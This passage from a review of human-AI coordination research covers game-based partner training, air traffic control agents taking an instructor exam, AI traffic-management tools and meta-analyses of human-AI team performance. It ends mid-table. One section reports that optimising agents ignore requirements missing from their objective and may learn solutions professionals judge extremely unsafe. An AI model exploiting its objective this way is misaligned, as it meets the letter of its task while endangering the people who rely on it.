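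Developers can also make training partners follow deliberately different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent trained this way with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. It was the only one of four agents with which people scored higher than with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). In 2,349 of 5,000 situations that arose in play, one known convention was more than 50% likely to apply. Recognising a partner's convention is therefore useful, but an agent also has to cope with the remaining situations, where no convention is a clear match.

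### Human proxies built from a large record of games

The proxies in Overcooked learned from a few hours of play at most. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, from an online community that plays the card game Hanabi. Players cooperate to put down cards in the right order, but each can see only the other players' cards. They have to use a limited number of hints to tell each other what to play. The maximum score is 25, and three mistakes reduce it to 0.

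Private conventions are especially harmful in this card game because a hint can mean almost anything two partners want it to. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was safe to play, which no newcomer would understand.

The researchers trained clones on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. The clones were brittle, as errors compounded once a game left familiar territory. Playing with copies of themselves, they scored 0 in 11–18% of two-player games and 66–76% of three-player games. To repair this without losing the human style, the researchers let each clone continue learning through self-play while penalising it for moving away from its original policy. In simplified form, training minimised

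(1 − λ) × (loss from play) + λ × D(clone, proxy)

D measures how far the proxy's action probabilities differ from the clone's. The weight λ sets the balance between playing well and playing like a person. After this training, the proxies scored 0 in fewer than 0.4% of games.

The proxies still played much like people. In two-player games that neither they nor the original clones had trained on, the proxies' most likely move matched the person's 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the clones' did. The person's move was among the proxies' four most likely moves 95% of the time. In three-player games, the proxies' most likely move matched the person's 43–44% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information about the cards they played.

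This is good evidence that the proxies resemble the recorded players, all of whom used one community's published conventions. A group of friends with their own habits might play quite differently. Dizdarević and colleagues also say that the proxies have not yet played with people, which would be the most direct test.

The challenge gives developers only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games to learn from, about 2% of the full record. It then tests their agents with the hidden proxies. The table gives mean scores over 1,000 games, or over 100 games for the language model.

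| Agent | Human data used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, a method for coordinating with strangers | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Clone improved by penalised self-play | Released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model | Written description of the conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
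| Clone alone | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Best response to a clone, for comparison | All games | 22.6 | 18.8 |

Learning a best response to a clone worked very well with the full record, but with only 2% of it, the same method did worse than one that used no human data, at least for two players. Few control rooms could supply close to 100,000 recordings of the same task, so the result with the small dataset is more relevant to them.

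Of the tested agents, the clone trained on the released games predicted human moves best but played worst with the proxies. It predicted well in ordinary human games, but its own mistakes soon led to situations unlike those games. A developer therefore cannot judge a future teammate by how accurately it predicts recorded behaviour.

### Partners with human delays and limited perception

In the cooking and card games, players take turns or move in steps, whereas a controlled process keeps changing while its operators think. The study closest to control systems, published in October 2026 by Simmons and colleagues at the University of Exeter, uses a modified version of *Lunar Lander*, a simulation in which a craft has to land gently between two flags. One partner controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Neither can land the craft alone or take over the other's controls.

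Following computational rationality, each simulated partner learns to score as highly as it can within human limits, without any instruction to be cautious or reckless. Each has a reaction delay of 140–190 milliseconds. After starting an input, it must wait an average of 120–150 milliseconds before starting the next, and it must hold each input for at least 80 milliseconds. The delays vary from one action to the next, with occasional slow responses like those of a distracted person.

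Partners also miss small changes. People notice a change in speed only when it is large enough relative to the speed itself, so a partner registers a new vertical or horizontal speed v when

|v − v_last| ≥ max(0.02, w × |v_last|)

Here v_last is the speed the partner last registered, and w ranges from 0.07 to 0.11, depending on the partner. If w is 0.09 and v_last is 1.0, the partner notices no change until the speed rises to 1.09 or falls to 0.91. The partner eventually notices a slow drift, because it always compares the current speed with the last one it registered. A similar rule applies to tilt. The same partner would notice a change of just under 1 degree when the craft is almost upright, but would need a larger change when the craft is leaning.

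Despite the limits, partners receive the exact rate of rotation and could use it to work out a tilt they are not supposed to have noticed. They cannot see whether the main engine is firing, although a person would see its exhaust.

The researchers trained 45 of these partners, each with its own delays and thresholds. The partners first learned to land the craft alone. Their policies then stayed fixed, and they operated only the side thrusters while the new agent learned to operate the main engine. The agent flew each landing with a randomly chosen partner and could see which thruster that partner had just fired.

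For comparison, the researchers trained agents by three other methods. A version of Fictitious Co-Play used 15 training runs, with partners saved at three skill levels. In population-based training, each of 46 agents learned with all the others. In joint training, two agents learned together and took turns to improve.

### What the lander's cross-play scores mean

Simmons and colleagues trained ten agents by each method and tested them in 96,000 landings. Each agent flew with 15 partners from each of the four families, and almost all of these partners were new to every agent. The table compares how agents scored with partners from the family they had trained with and with partners from the other three.

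| Agent's training partners | Same kind | Other kinds | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like limits | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 | +23.1 to +125.3 |
| Population-based | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 | −58.3 to −15.8 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 | −70.7 to −28.9 |
| Joint training | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 | −51.1 to +5.5 |

Only the agent trained with limited partners did better with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with the kind it trained with, and Simmons and colleagues present this as the clearest result. But limited partners were the hardest for every agent to work with, and they were among the unfamiliar partners for every agent except this one. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the changes in performance difficult to compare.

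The comparison is fairer if the limited partners are left out of the "other kinds". Calculated from the published scores, the drop for population-based training then shrinks from about 35 points to 10, and the drop for Fictitious Co-Play from about 48 to 22. Most of the apparent dependence on familiar partners therefore comes from the limited partners, a difficult group.

When two agents flew with the same partners, from families neither had trained with, the new method scored 4.5 points below population-based training and 4.0 above Fictitious Co-Play. Neither difference was significant. It beat joint training by 27.5 points. With the limited partners, it beat Fictitious Co-Play by 20.8 points, which was only just significant, but was not reliably ahead of population-based training. The new method is therefore about as good as the best alternatives in cross-play, and would be more useful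 only if its partners prepare an agent better for real people.

### How human the simulated partners are

To find out how closely the partners resembled people, the researchers asked 20 colleagues and acquaintances who were new to the game to make ten landings each, alone. They compared these with solo landings by the 45 limited partners and by 45 agents without limits, using 22 measures such as how long each press lasted and how fast the craft came down. They combined the measures into a single figure, the energy distance:

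distance = 2 × (average difference between the groups) − (average difference within group 1) − (average difference within group 2)

The distance measure subtracts the differences within each group so that a varied group does not seem far away just because its members differ from one another. The limited partners were 4.12 from the human players, and the unlimited agents were 7.41. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart, and 95% of such splits gave a distance between 0.57 and 3.03. The limits therefore made the partners more like people, but still distinguishable from them.

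Some individual measures matched well and others did not.

| Average | People | Limited partners | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Main engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Time with no thruster firing | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Score | 77 | 109 | 286 |

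The limited partners pressed the side thrusters for about as long as people did, but they corrected a tilt more than twice as fast and spent less time doing nothing. Reaction delays probably explain only part of human slowness, since people also hesitate, wait to see what happens and misjudge the craft's movement. Human scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 211 compared with 50, because some people landed consistently and others nearly always crashed. Practising with these partners therefore does not expose an agent to the full range of human ability.

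When the paper appeared, no person had yet flown with any of the trained agents, but a study with 100 participants was planned. Each participant was to fly alone and with all four types of agent, then rank the agents and say whether they had supported the way that person wanted to fly. The study may be most useful for showing whether the order of the agents by people's scores matches their order in cross-play. Researchers rely heavily on cross-play because it needs no human participants, but they have rarely tested directly how well it predicts performance with people.

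### Working out a partner's strategy during play

The agents described so far may adjust to a partner, but most do not explicitly estimate what that partner is doing. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that does. A neural network first learns to summarise recorded games between simulated players, and a second program groups the summaries into a small number of strategies. The agent then learns how to respond to each strategy.

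During play, TALENTS gives every strategy a weight. After each of the partner's actions, it raises the weights of strategies that predicted the action well and lowers the others. It then takes a small share α of the total weight and divides it equally among all K strategies:

new weight = (1 − α) × (updated weight) + α/K

This last step matters when a partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two strategies, and each action is three times as likely under the one the partner is following. After 100 actions under the first strategy, a method without sharing would need about 100 actions under the second before its estimate switched. If α is 0.02, the second strategy's weight never falls below 1%, so four actions are enough.

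In a trial with 119 people, teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of two other agents. Participants rated its teamwork as more fluent than the simpler agent's and trusted it more, but neither rating was significantly better than the other agent's. People took only three or four actions in the time an agent could take ten, so the researchers slowed all the agents to human speed. Otherwise, a high team score might have reflected only the agent's speed.

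With simulated partners, TALENTS did best in three of four kitchens. In the fourth, where the partners had strictly separate duties, an ordinary best-response agent scored higher. For example, it scored 56 points to TALENTS's 34 when both had trained with the same partners. The paper suggests that TALENTS trained with too many unhelpful partners to master the task itself. This is a concern for control rooms, where duties are also often divided.

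An agent may also face an unfamiliar task and an unfamiliar partner at the same time. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both during training. Their agent practised with partners of different skill levels in thousands of computer-generated kitchens. It also had to predict how the kitchen would look one step later, which is difficult without anticipating the partner.

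In tests with 73 people, this agent scored significantly higher than five others in two kitchens that were new to it, even though four of the five had trained in those kitchens. Players rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. It also came first in cross-play and when paired with a human proxy. The matching results in this study are encouraging for the two simulated tests, but such tests may still rank closely matched agents in the wrong order, even if they can identify a clear winner.

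Varied kitchens and the prediction task probably contributed a good deal to the result. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores. Variety among partners does not seem to explain the result by itself, because by Zhang and colleagues' measure, their partners were no more varied than those used for Fictitious Co-Play and less varied than those of another agent that scored lower.

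The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, two pots still needed onions. With a skilled partner, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to add the last onion. With a beginner, it tended to take its onion to the pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

Other researchers are trying to make human proxies adjustable. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) used a vision-language model to write short descriptions of recorded behaviour, then trained a cloned policy to follow these descriptions. In principle, a developer could ask for a cautious or an impatient partner without recording more people.

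Paired with a human proxy in Overcooked, these clones scored 152 in a cramped kitchen and 228 in a larger one, while ordinary clones scored 116 and 216. The researchers did not test them with people. They tested steering on a robot arm that moves a box, not in Overcooked, and used a language model to judge how well the behaviour matched the request. It is much harder to establish whether a clone told to act like a cautious operator would also make a cautious operator's mistakes.

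### What games leave out of supervisory control

An agent in a game can learn about its partner quickly because the partner acts several times a second. In the worked example, TALENTS detected a change of strategy after only four actions. If an air traffic controller acts once every ten minutes, four actions take 40 minutes. Her waiting also gives the agent some information, but not much if she would usually wait under either strategy.

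Every agent in these experiments also learned from a score its designers had fixed in advance. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method may produce poor partners if the score does not reflect how people approach the task. A control room has no agreed score. Dropping an onion wastes only a few seconds, so players also have little reason to check a partner's work or take back control.

In other ways, the games are harder than real work. Most participants had minutes to get used to an agent they could not talk to, whereas an operator would normally have training with new equipment and could work with it for years. Carroll's participants began adapting to difficult agents within a single session, so an agent that is awkward to work with at first might be good after a month if its behaviour is regular enough to learn.

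Control rooms also have written procedures, so an agent could be given many conventions instead of having to infer them. In two-player Hanabi, a description of the players' conventions raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 5.4 to 9.9. That was still far below the best agents' scores, but DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, and newer language models would probably make better use of the description. An agent would still have to observe operators to learn their unwritten habits, such as a controller's preference for waiting five minutes before a turn.

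Even the most varied training covers only some kinds of surprise. In Zhang's new kitchens, the pots and onions are in different places, but soup always cooks the same way. None of these experiments included an equipment failure that changes the process just as the operator abandons the usual strategy.

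## Assessment by instructors and use in working control rooms

Air traffic control has no agreed score for performance, but instructors examine trainees, decide whether they control traffic well enough to continue, and give written reasons for their grades. In 2025, two AI agents took a version of one of these exams. The agents came from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* reports the results.

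### Adapting the exam for machines

New trainees at NATS spend five months on a Basic course. Alongside classroom work, they control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises set in an invented sector (a block of airspace with its own controller). Instructors grade six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. Controlling covers technique, such as accurate turns and timely climbs. Coordination means agreeing with neighbouring sectors where and at what level each aircraft will cross the boundary, and keeping to those agreements.

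The researchers held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which parts of the course an agent could take. They left out communication and human factors. The agents sent instructions through software instead of by radio, and agreements with other sectors were fixed in advance, so the agents had to keep them but not negotiate them. These changes made the exam easier than the trainees' version, and the missing parts are important to anyone who has to work beside the agent.

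Developers could use the practice exercises freely but could not see the three exam exercises, which lasted 30 minutes each. An instructor watched each run, graded each competency on a four-point scale and explained the grades in a report. A certified assessor then considered all the reports and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. The exam has no fixed pass mark. A few small errors rarely fail a candidate, but a repeated flaw in technique may.

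### The digital twin

The agents took the exam in a digital twin, a detailed computer replica of a real system. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin reproduces the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre, using a live data feed and records of more than 20 million flights. A researcher can give one sector to an agent while recorded traffic continues everywhere else. Once an aircraft enters the agent's sector, the twin simulates its movement, because the agent's instructions may differ from those in the recording. A single sector can run at about 50 times normal speed, which helps agents that learn by trial and error. People can also control neighbouring sectors or take individual aircraft away from the agent, so the twin could support experiments on teams. In the exam, however, the agents worked alone.

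Real aircraft respond differently to the same instruction because their weight, the wind and airline procedures vary. The twin learns this variation from past flights and adds it to BADA, a standard model of aircraft performance. Pepper and colleagues tested its best single predictions on a week of traffic from 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the predicted vertical speed was off by an average of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA alone. Even so, an error of 566 feet per minute that lasted two minutes would add up to more than the 1,000 feet of vertical separation.

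For the exam, the researchers switched to a predictor that imitates the training college's own simulator, so that the conflicts instructors had designed would occur as intended. To check this, they replayed trainees' instructions in the twin and compared the aircraft's positions with the college's records. In the three exam exercises, the average error was at most 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 37 feet vertically. Between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed within the limits instructors had suggested, and the researchers checked the others by hand. The agents therefore faced much the same traffic as trainees do, but they did not have to handle real London traffic.

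### How far instructors agree

A grade is not much use if another instructor would have given a very different one, so the researchers tested how closely instructors agreed. They replayed 19 runs of about half an hour, some by trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors graded each. The mean Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means two instructors ranked the runs in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

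The researchers also report a Kendall's W of 0.64, but this is nearly the same result in another form. If m instructors rank the same runs without ties and their mean correlation is r, then

W = (1 + (m − 1) × r) / m

With m = 7 and r = 0.59, W is 0.65.

Randomly shuffling the grades produced much lower correlations, so the agreement was not due to chance. The researchers call it strong, but "moderate" seems a better word for 0.59. Averaging over several instructors would make the grades more dependable. If 0.59 is the reliability of one instructor's grades, the usual formula for the average of seven gives

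7 × 0.59 / (1 + 6 × 0.59) ≈ 0.91

The agents' grades were not based on seven instructors' opinions per run, but neither are trainees' grades. Instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees, so unfamiliar machine behaviour did not seem to make grading harder.

### Hawk and Falcon

The agent Hawk follows rules its developers took from interviews with experts, training materials and instructors' comments on its practice runs. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens routes and reduces the time spent below cruising level.

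The other agent, Falcon, is an optimiser that plans each aircraft's path as a series of points and levels. It tries many variations and searches further around the best ones. Its objective rewards safe, efficient routes, and every plan must take the aircraft to its agreed exit.

| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
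| Hawk, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Falcon coordinated well because its developers had made the exit conditions compulsory. In January, Hawk missed three exit levels, one by enough to affect two other sectors. The assessor also found that Hawk sometimes made short-term plans without considering the wider traffic situation.

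The developers responded to these comments by changing Hawk's rules to give exit levels more priority and to look for conflicts sooner, so that Hawk could move aircraft into position early. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed level, and the assessor was satisfied with the planning. Rules are easy to correct in this way because a developer can find the one that caused a mistake and rewrite it.

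Hawk's August grades cannot fairly be compared with Falcon's, since Falcon was not graded again. Hawk probably took the same three exercises both times, as the researchers describe only three. By August, Hawk's developers had read detailed criticism of how it handled those exercises, so part of the improvement may not carry over to other traffic.

Hawk passed three of the four competencies but failed safety. Pepper and colleagues describe it as close to a pass, and suggest that current agents are approaching human proficiency in routine situations. The claim about human proficiency looks premature, both because Hawk failed safety and because a human trainee who passes this course is only ready for more advanced training.

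### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring that they stay apart

Both agents kept every pair of aircraft at least the minimum distance apart but still failed on safety. Falcon's assessor noted several situations in which the agent had not ensured separation. Hawk's assessor listed an unsafe instruction as well as the six failures mentioned earlier. The college teaches trainees to give instructions that will keep aircraft separated even if no further instruction follows, and even if the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly.

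Suppose one aircraft is at 30,000 feet and needs to climb to 36,000, while another is crossing its path at 33,000. In three minutes they will be 5 nautical miles apart and still closing. If the first aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet per minute, it will reach 34,000 feet after two minutes and be safely above the other a minute before they come that close. A program that relies on this forecast can let it climb straight to 36,000 feet.

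But if the aircraft is heavy and climbs at only 1,000 feet per minute, it will be at exactly 33,000 feet when the three minutes are up. A controller who follows the college's method would first clear it to 32,000 feet and continue the climb after the two aircraft have passed. That instruction is safe at any rate of climb, even if the radio fails immediately afterwards, but it makes the climb less efficient. When the forecast is right, both methods produce zero losses of separation, so an evaluator cannot tell from the number of losses which method the agent used.

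A strict instructor might also fault the controller with the two converging airliners, because she leaves them on course for the same point for five minutes, relying on being able to turn one later. An agent that copied her perfectly would do the same. Experienced controllers may have good reasons to wait, but what they do may differ from what beginners are taught, and a developer who wants to copy experts has to choose between the two.

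An optimiser's weakness, by contrast, is that it ignores any requirement missing from its objective. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier study for penalising only actual losses of separation. An agent trained that way may learn solutions that a professional would judge extremely unsafe. Their own aim is for aircraft to stay 5 nautical miles apart even without further instructions. Falcon's coordination grade suggests that an optimiser can reliably meet a professional requirement once someone has expressed it precisely.

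Expert knowledge is hard to express precisely. Hawk's developers had interviewed experts at length, and Hawk still failed on safety twice, perhaps because experts cannot put everything they know into rules. The exam therefore doesn't show whether copying experts or optimising is better, and two prototypes from one project would be too few to settle that anyway. The exam is useful mainly because the assessors commented on faults that neither the rules nor the objective had covered. The researchers plan to turn such comments into numerical objectives, and then have experts judge the resulting agents.

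Carvell and colleagues also addressed the tendency of agents that learn by trial and error to make many small corrections, which would annoy pilots. Such an agent might order three turns of 10 degrees where a controller would order one of 30. The researchers trained agents with a few simple actions and a penalty for acting often, so the agents learned to act in short bursts. A separate program then combined each burst into one instruction. In a route-following test, an agent with five actions did about as well as one with 37, and the combining step meant it gave far fewer instructions. The tests were much simpler than the exam, with only one or two aircraft in an artificial sector.

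### What controllers use now

According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing*, published in January 2026, no operational system makes controllers' decisions for them. Existing tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts. Carvell and colleagues explain that controllers in the UK can also test an instruction on screen to see its likely effect, but the software does not suggest instructions.

ARGOS, which the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL is developing for its control centre in Maastricht, comes closest to being an exception. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that would show controllers the conflict-free solutions and propose the best. Under certain conditions, such as night traffic, it could carry out solutions by itself. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing* calls ARGOS a prototype that relies on heuristics (hand-designed problem-solving methods) instead of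 the latest AI techniques.

Hendrickx's presentation on the project, *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, contrasts two approaches to automation. In one, users help to develop tools that speed up their decisions. In the other, operators monitor a machine that makes most of the decisions, and designers pay too little attention to what operators need. ARGOS's night mode would give controllers the monitoring role, whatever its designers intend. EUROCONTROL's *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services* (2026), a call for tenders that closed on 22 June, suggests that the system was still under development in mid-2026. This evidence is indirect and does not show whether any part of ARGOS is already in service.

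AI advice is now widely used in the US to plan traffic, but not to separate aircraft. The FAA introduced a system called SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026 and announced on 10 November that it would extend it to all 22 en route control centres. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (Pope, 2026) explains that the system uses 200 streams of data, including weather, traffic and staffing, to predict where there will be too many flights and find ones to reroute before congestion builds up. Specialists review the results and send recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to act on them. Controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026).

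SMART therefore does not contradict the claim about controllers' decisions, although it affects the traffic they receive. The FAA says SMART helped to reroute 180 flights in its first seven weeks, or fewer than four a day, and that each of them was on average 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. The published figures do not include how often managers rejected a recommendation, or whether they were right to, so they give little indication of how well people and the system work together.

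In October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to suspend the system until the agency answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. If that evaluation began at the launch, it would run until 20 December, so the FAA announced the expansion a little over halfway through. In the announcement, the FAA did not address the questions about testing and training. Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, cites other critics who say the programme will not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control.

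Researchers give different reasons why so little of controllers' decision-making is automated. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing* attributes this to research that simplifies the job until it no longer resembles real control. The route-planning paper cited at the beginning attributes it to controllers' reluctance to accept decision aids, though in simulators they have sometimes preferred optimised advice to advice modelled on their own habits. Pepper and colleagues emphasise how hard it is to prove that an agent is safe. Regulators have published general principles for machine learning in air traffic management but no detailed standards. It is also unclear whether an agent needs approval separately from the digital twin or together with it.

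Proving safety is probably the biggest obstacle at the moment. SMART spread within weeks, and a poor recommendation from it would usually cause a delay, which a manager can prevent by rejecting the recommendation. An agent that separates aircraft would have to meet a far stricter standard, and neither Hawk nor Falcon has yet met the standard for beginners.

### Stating intentions in words

With SMART, and in the planned daytime use of ARGOS, the machine makes a proposal and a person responds. Language models make it practical for the operator to go first, by saying what they want in ordinary words and then checking the machine's plan. The agent then has less need to infer their intentions from clicks or past decisions.

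In *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation*, Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues (2026) tried this with two robot arms that take apart components of electric-car batteries. A vision system lists the visible parts and their positions. The operator types a request for each arm, such as to remove one particular cell. A language model then works out the order of removal and adds any necessary steps the operator left out, such as taking out the screws first.

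To catch errors, the system runs the same model six times to produce six plans. Another run of the model checks these plans against a set of rules and selects the first that satisfies them all. A simple program then deletes any object in that plan that is not on the vision system's list. The operator reviews the result and presses a button to start the robots.

The researchers first tested the planning on 600 requests, three for each of 200 real scenes, and repeated each request three times. A single run of the model produced a fully correct plan 76.1% of the time. The complete system did so 82.4% of the time, but took an average of 32.7 seconds instead of 5.6. More than one in six of its plans were still wrong, so the operator's review was an important safeguard. The model, Qwen3-32B, was small enough to run on one desktop computer, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably make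 fewer mistakes.

Seven people with no experience of controlling robots then used the system. Each made two requests. All 14 plans matched what the participants wanted, and the robots carried them out successfully. The participants took an average of 198 seconds to approve a plan and start the robots, and rated their workload at about 15 out of 100.

Fourteen successes are encouraging but not conclusive. If the true success rate were 82.4%, as in the larger test, 14 successes in a row would still happen about 7% of the time. The trial also had no control condition in which people used a different interface or a simpler planner. The researchers report that an expert entering coordinates by hand, without the language model, took 300 seconds, but this was one person's average over three attempts, and they say it is not a paired comparison. Because every plan was acceptable, the trial could not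 show whether beginners would notice a bad one.

Having operators state their intentions avoids some of the guesswork in the earlier models of drone operators, whose priorities were hard to estimate from their actions. It doesn't help with habits that operators cannot describe. It also takes time, which matters more with moving aircraft than with a battery on a bench. An air traffic controller who needed 198 seconds to type a request and check the answer would use about two-thirds of the five minutes she leaves herself before the crossing. She could instead state standing preferences at the start of a shift, such as a margin of 7 miles and no turns more than five minutes ahead, and update them when the weather changes.

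## Reviews and meta-analyses of human-machine teams

The trial with two robot arms did not establish what the planner and its users gained by working together. Researchers in other fields have often compared human-machine teams with the person alone and with the machine alone, and reviews have pooled the results. Few of the pooled experiments involved supervisory control.

### Better than the person, worse than the better partner

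Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They distinguish human augmentation, in which a person with AI does better than the person alone, from human–AI synergy, in which the combination does better than the stronger partner alone.

To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they used Hedges' g:

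g = J × (average of the combination − average of the baseline) / S

S is the standard deviation of the scores, and J is a correction for small samples that is slightly below 1. Suppose people average 70 points alone and 76 with AI, the AI averages 79 alone, and S is 10. Then g is about 0.6 when the team is compared with the person alone, and about −0.3 when it is compared with the AI alone. The AI has helped the person but would have scored higher alone.

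In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations performed better than people alone (pooled effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (−0.23). The benefit to people may be somewhat overstated, because the meta-analysis found signs of publication bias in that comparison but not in the comparison with the better partner.

| Experiments | g against the better partner | 95% confidence interval |
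|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creative tasks comes from only 34 results, so it could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that a person can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks both partners made the whole decision.

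The relative skill of the person and the AI made a larger difference. The review discusses an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When people identified birds with an equally accurate AI, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help.

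If the participant and the AI made errors independently, exactly one of them would be right about 48% of the hotel reviews. Always siding with the AI would give the right answer in 69% of those cases, but the participants' overall score implies that they were right in only about 60%. In the bird task, participants would have been right in 61% of such cases by always trusting their own judgement, but they were right in about 86%. These rough estimates fit Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

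### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, extract the numbers and update the analysis. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35. The confidence interval for this shortfall overlaps widely with the one in the earlier review, so there is no good evidence that combinations have become worse.

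Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different family check more. They describe their own checks as a sanity check, not a formal reliability study.

Dividing the work between the person and the AI seems promising. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned each a separate part of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not significant. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results against both baselines. Other differences between the experiments could explain this association, but it fits the idea that people often choose badly between two complete answers.

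### Experiments that gave people little chance to learn

Another explanation for the poor results is that most participants could not learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Studies typically had one session and no practice, with a median of 30 trials. Only ten studies told participants whether their answers were right.

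Compared with the better partner alone, team results averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but the evidence for a difference was weak. The evidence was stronger among studies in which the AI explained its answers, where the average was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may therefore help mainly when people can check whether the AI was right.

The 0.30 estimate comes from just 24 results and has a credible interval from −0.18 to 0.48. No study varied feedback experimentally. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had trial-by-trial data, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

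Air traffic controllers get far more practice and feedback than these participants, but the feedback is incomplete. A controller who rejects an advisory sees the result of her own solution but never learns what the advisory would have achieved. Replaying the case in a simulator could show her.

### What the averages mean for a control room

In more than 95% of the combinations in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This resembles a controller considering an advisory more than an operator and an agent each working some of the controls. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that one partner cannot do alone, which rules out games like the two-person lunar landing. The 2026 analysis excludes rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so several of the aids that pilots and controllers have tried would not qualify.

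Average scores are also a poor guide to rare failures. If an AI fails badly once in 1,000 cases, only about 3% of participants would encounter a failure in a session of 30 trials. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth keeping for such cases even if the AI is better on average. They also accept augmentation as a suitable measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, as is currently the case for keeping aircraft separated.

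The finding about relative skill is probably the most useful one for control rooms. The agents Hawk and Falcon failed a beginners' exam in air traffic control, so an experienced controller is presumably still the better partner, and the 2024 results suggest that such teams tend to gain from working together. They also suggest that if agents overtake controllers, a controller's corrections will more often make things worse. Controllers would then be there mainly to catch rare failures, and would need to be skilled at catching them.

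### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

Experiments with a software pilot come closer to control work. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) studied three-person crews flying a simulated drone to photograph targets. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agree on height and speed, and the photographer reports when the picture is good. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot in ACT-R, a general simulation of human memory and decision-making, drawing on studies of human crews. The software pilot could read and write text messages.

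Ten crews had the synthetic pilot, ten had an inexperienced human pilot, and ten had an experimenter who flew the drone and followed a script for requesting information and passing it on at the right time. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes in a single seven-hour session.

| Pilot | Crew's score | Pilot's own score | Efficiency at targets | Status updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
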